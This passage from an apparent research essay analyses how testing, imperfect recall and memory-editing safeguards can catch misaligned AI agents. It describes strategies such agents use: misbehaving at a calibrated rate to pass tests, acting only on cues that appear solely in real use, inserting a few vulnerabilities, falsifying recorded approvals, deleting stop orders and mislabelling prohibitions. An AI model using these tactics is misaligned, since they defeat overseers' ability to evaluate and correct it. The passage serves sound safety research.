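A weak cue can make this difference. If half of all tasks are tests, and some detail appears in 60% of real tasks and 40% of tests, an agent that sees the detail lowers *t* from 0.5 to 0.4. Testers can still catch the agent, because it also misbehaves in the tests that contain the detail. Larger temptations require more tests. If the agent gained 90 from misconduct instead of 8, it would behave only if *t* were at least 0.9, which means at least nine tests for every real task.

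*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a case where people can't punish the agent, only decline to deploy it. They don't know whether the agent is aligned or misaligned. They give it *N* tests and deploy it if it behaves well in all of them. The agent can't tell the tests from the real task and remembers none of its earlier actions.

An aligned agent always behaves well. A misaligned one gets *R* for misbehaving in real use, −1 for behaving well there, and 0 if people don't deploy it. If it behaves well with probability *p* each time, it passes every test with probability *pᴺ*, so its expected payoff is

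*pᴺ*[*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*].

This is highest at *p* = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). If *R* is 4 and there is one test, the agent behaves well 40% of the time, so it has a 40% chance of passing. With five tests, it behaves well in two tasks out of three but passes all five only 13% of the time. With 20 tests, it passes them all about 0.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that each extra test lowers the agent's chance of passing them all, even though it becomes more likely to behave well in each one.

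The tests also affect how a misaligned agent behaves after passing them, because it has to keep the same *p* in real use. After five tests, it would still behave well two times out of three.

Tests are less effective if the agent doesn't mind behaving well in real use. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe a coding assistant that takes 1,000 tests before doing 10,000 real tasks. If a misaligned assistant always wrote insecure code 1% of the time, passing every test would reduce the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But an assistant that chooses its rate strategically, and values writing secure code the same as not being deployed, does best by writing insecure code in about one task in 1,000. It then passes all the tests 37% of the time and, if it does, inserts about ten vulnerabilities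 on average in the real tasks. The tests still prevent most of the damage, since an assistant that recognised them could write insecure code in all 10,000 real tasks.

People could also let the agent remember everything but keep the number of tests secret. Chen and colleagues find that this can work nearly as well if people choose the number at random and bind themselves to it. But after the largest possible number of tests, a misaligned agent knows that the task is real and misbehaves. People who doubt the agent would rather break their rule than deploy it at that point. The agent expects this, so the same problem arises one step earlier, and so on back to the start. People therefore gain nothing from these tests unless they can bind themselves. With imperfect recall, the tests remain useful because the agent never knows that testing is over.

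The agent may still find cues in the task itself. According to Chen and colleagues, enough tests will catch almost every misaligned agent if each cue it might see also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. This result doesn't cover cues that appear only in real use. In the example with *R* = 4, suppose the agent sees such a cue in a share *q* of real tasks. A plan to misbehave only when it sees the cue would earn it 4*q* − (1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 1 if deployed. If *q* is above 1/5, this payoff is positive, and with enough tests the plan becomes the agent's best option. The agent then passes every test, however many more tests people add.

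Studies in 2025 and 2026 found that language models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each better at this than the same company's older models.

An agent can even use the results of earlier tests to work out whether it is being tested. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers two AI agents that watch a simulation of themselves in the same situation before choosing whether to cooperate. Both would gain if both cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, the real agents can tell that they are real because they saw one, so they defect. In another version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that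 no further simulation runs. No agent can then tell whether it is real, and cooperation becomes possible because a defection at one level can cause defections at the levels above. The same arrangement can also support extortion.

A tester who lets a deployed agent keep its corrections faces a similar difficulty, because the agent may learn from a real customer's note that its tests are over. Chen and colleagues mention that a tester could let an agent build up memories, pause it, and run several copies from that point. Some copies could do tests while another continues the real work, all with the same corrections in their notes. But testers would have to simulate everything the test copies might check, including files, websites and the customer's replies.

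The method also requires a task that people can simulate and whose result they can judge, and the agent must gain from misconduct only when the task is real. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mathematical proof is easy to judge but long-term planning may not be. Kovařík and colleagues show that if a misaligned agent can misbehave in a way that testers don't recognise, it will prefer this to behaving well. Chen and colleagues add that repeatedly simulating an agent with altered memories may be unethical if AI systems can have welfare.

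### Would a corrigible agent choose to forget?

Suppose an agent finds a password that would let it disable its own shutdown switch. If the agent is corrigible and sure to remain so, it gains nothing by deleting the password, since it can leave it unused. An agent that wants to resist shutdown will keep the password. So if agents can choose whether to forget the password, those most willing to do so may be the ones least likely to use it.

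A corrigible agent may still have reason to guard against its later sessions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a later session, working under different instructions, will use the password and do damage worth 500, and that the password also has legitimate uses worth 3. Deleting it prevents an expected loss of 5 and gives up 3, so the agent should prefer to delete it.

But it should report the password before it forgets anything, since a corrigible agent tells its programmers about broken safety measures. The programmers can then change the password, which makes any remaining copies useless. If the agent deletes the password without telling anyone, the security flaw remains and people lose evidence of it.

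Some information stays dangerous after the agent reports it, such as a list of signs that distinguish tests from real use. An offer to forget the list would reveal little about the agent's aims. In Chen and colleagues' model, an aligned agent loses nothing by forgetting, but a misaligned one would also agree to forget if people would otherwise refuse to deploy it, because it might still pass the tests without the list.

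It is also hard to verify that the agent has forgotten. Copies may remain elsewhere, even with secure hardware, and the agent may work out the same signs again. If people know what to look for and can search all of the agent's storage, they can delete the information themselves. An agent's decision to forget is most useful when only the agent knows which information is dangerous, but that is also when people are least able to check whether it has forgotten.

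### Safeguards on memory editing

Developers can let an agent manage most of its notes but restrict the edits that could remove a correction. One option is to keep standing instructions where the agent can read but not edit them. This option has the best evidence, since restoring the exact wording of rules after compaction prevented violations in the tests described earlier.

The main objection to protecting an instruction is that it persists even when it is wrong or outdated. Someone has to be responsible for changing it, and the agent needs a way to report that it no longer makes sense. Protecting the instruction also doesn't protect the facts it depends on. If the rule is "delete nothing without approval", an agent that can write notes can get around it by falsely recording the user's approval. The software should therefore take approvals directly from the user's messages.

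Developers can also record every deletion, including the deleted text and the time. This lets them restore a lost correction and makes it riskier for the agent to delete one on purpose. In the stop-order example, the agent kept its orders once the chance of discovery was high enough.

A record of an agent's deletions misses anything the agent never wrote down. An agent can also replace "stop the migration" with "the user commented on the migration", so the record has to cover edits and summaries too. If the agent can read the record, it regains whatever it deleted, and the entries may reveal that its tests are over. People should therefore store the record where the agent can't see it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives the example of a medical AI system that looks for blood donors and has to delete what it knows about unsuitable candidates. A full record of deletions would undermine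 their privacy by preserving that information. Developers could record only that a deletion took place, but then they couldn't restore the text.

The software could require human approval before the agent deletes certain notes, such as a user's prohibitions, reports of safety faults and requests to stop. A person can then catch a mistaken deletion before it affects the next session, whereas a record of deletions helps only after someone reads it.

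Requiring a reviewer to approve the deletion of protected notes takes time and attention. If one compaction would remove 200 protected lines and the reviewer spends ten seconds on each, the agent waits more than half an hour. Reviewers may start approving requests without reading them. If the agent decides which notes are protected, it can also avoid review by labelling a prohibition as a progress note. Approval is therefore most practical for a short list of notes that the software or the user has marked as protected. Even then, the agent may fail to use a note that it isn't allowed to delete.

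The last option is to train the model that writes the notes separately from the model that acts on them. Developers could reward the writer for preserving instructions accurately, and not for success at the task, so that it doesn't learn to leave out orders to stop. Training the two models in separate stages, as in Memory-R1, isn't enough if the writer's reward still depends on what the other model does.

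A writer with its own reward may produce less useful notes, because it never learns which facts the reader needs. Separate training can also leave the pair with a poor way of using limited memory, as in the two-coin problem. Developers could reduce these problems by having the separately trained writer handle only instructions and corrections, while another model writes the ordinary notes. But the acting model could still learn to ignore the corrections it reads. It also produces much of the text that the writer summarises, so if it falsely reports that the user has withdrawn an order, even an accurate writer may repeat the claim.
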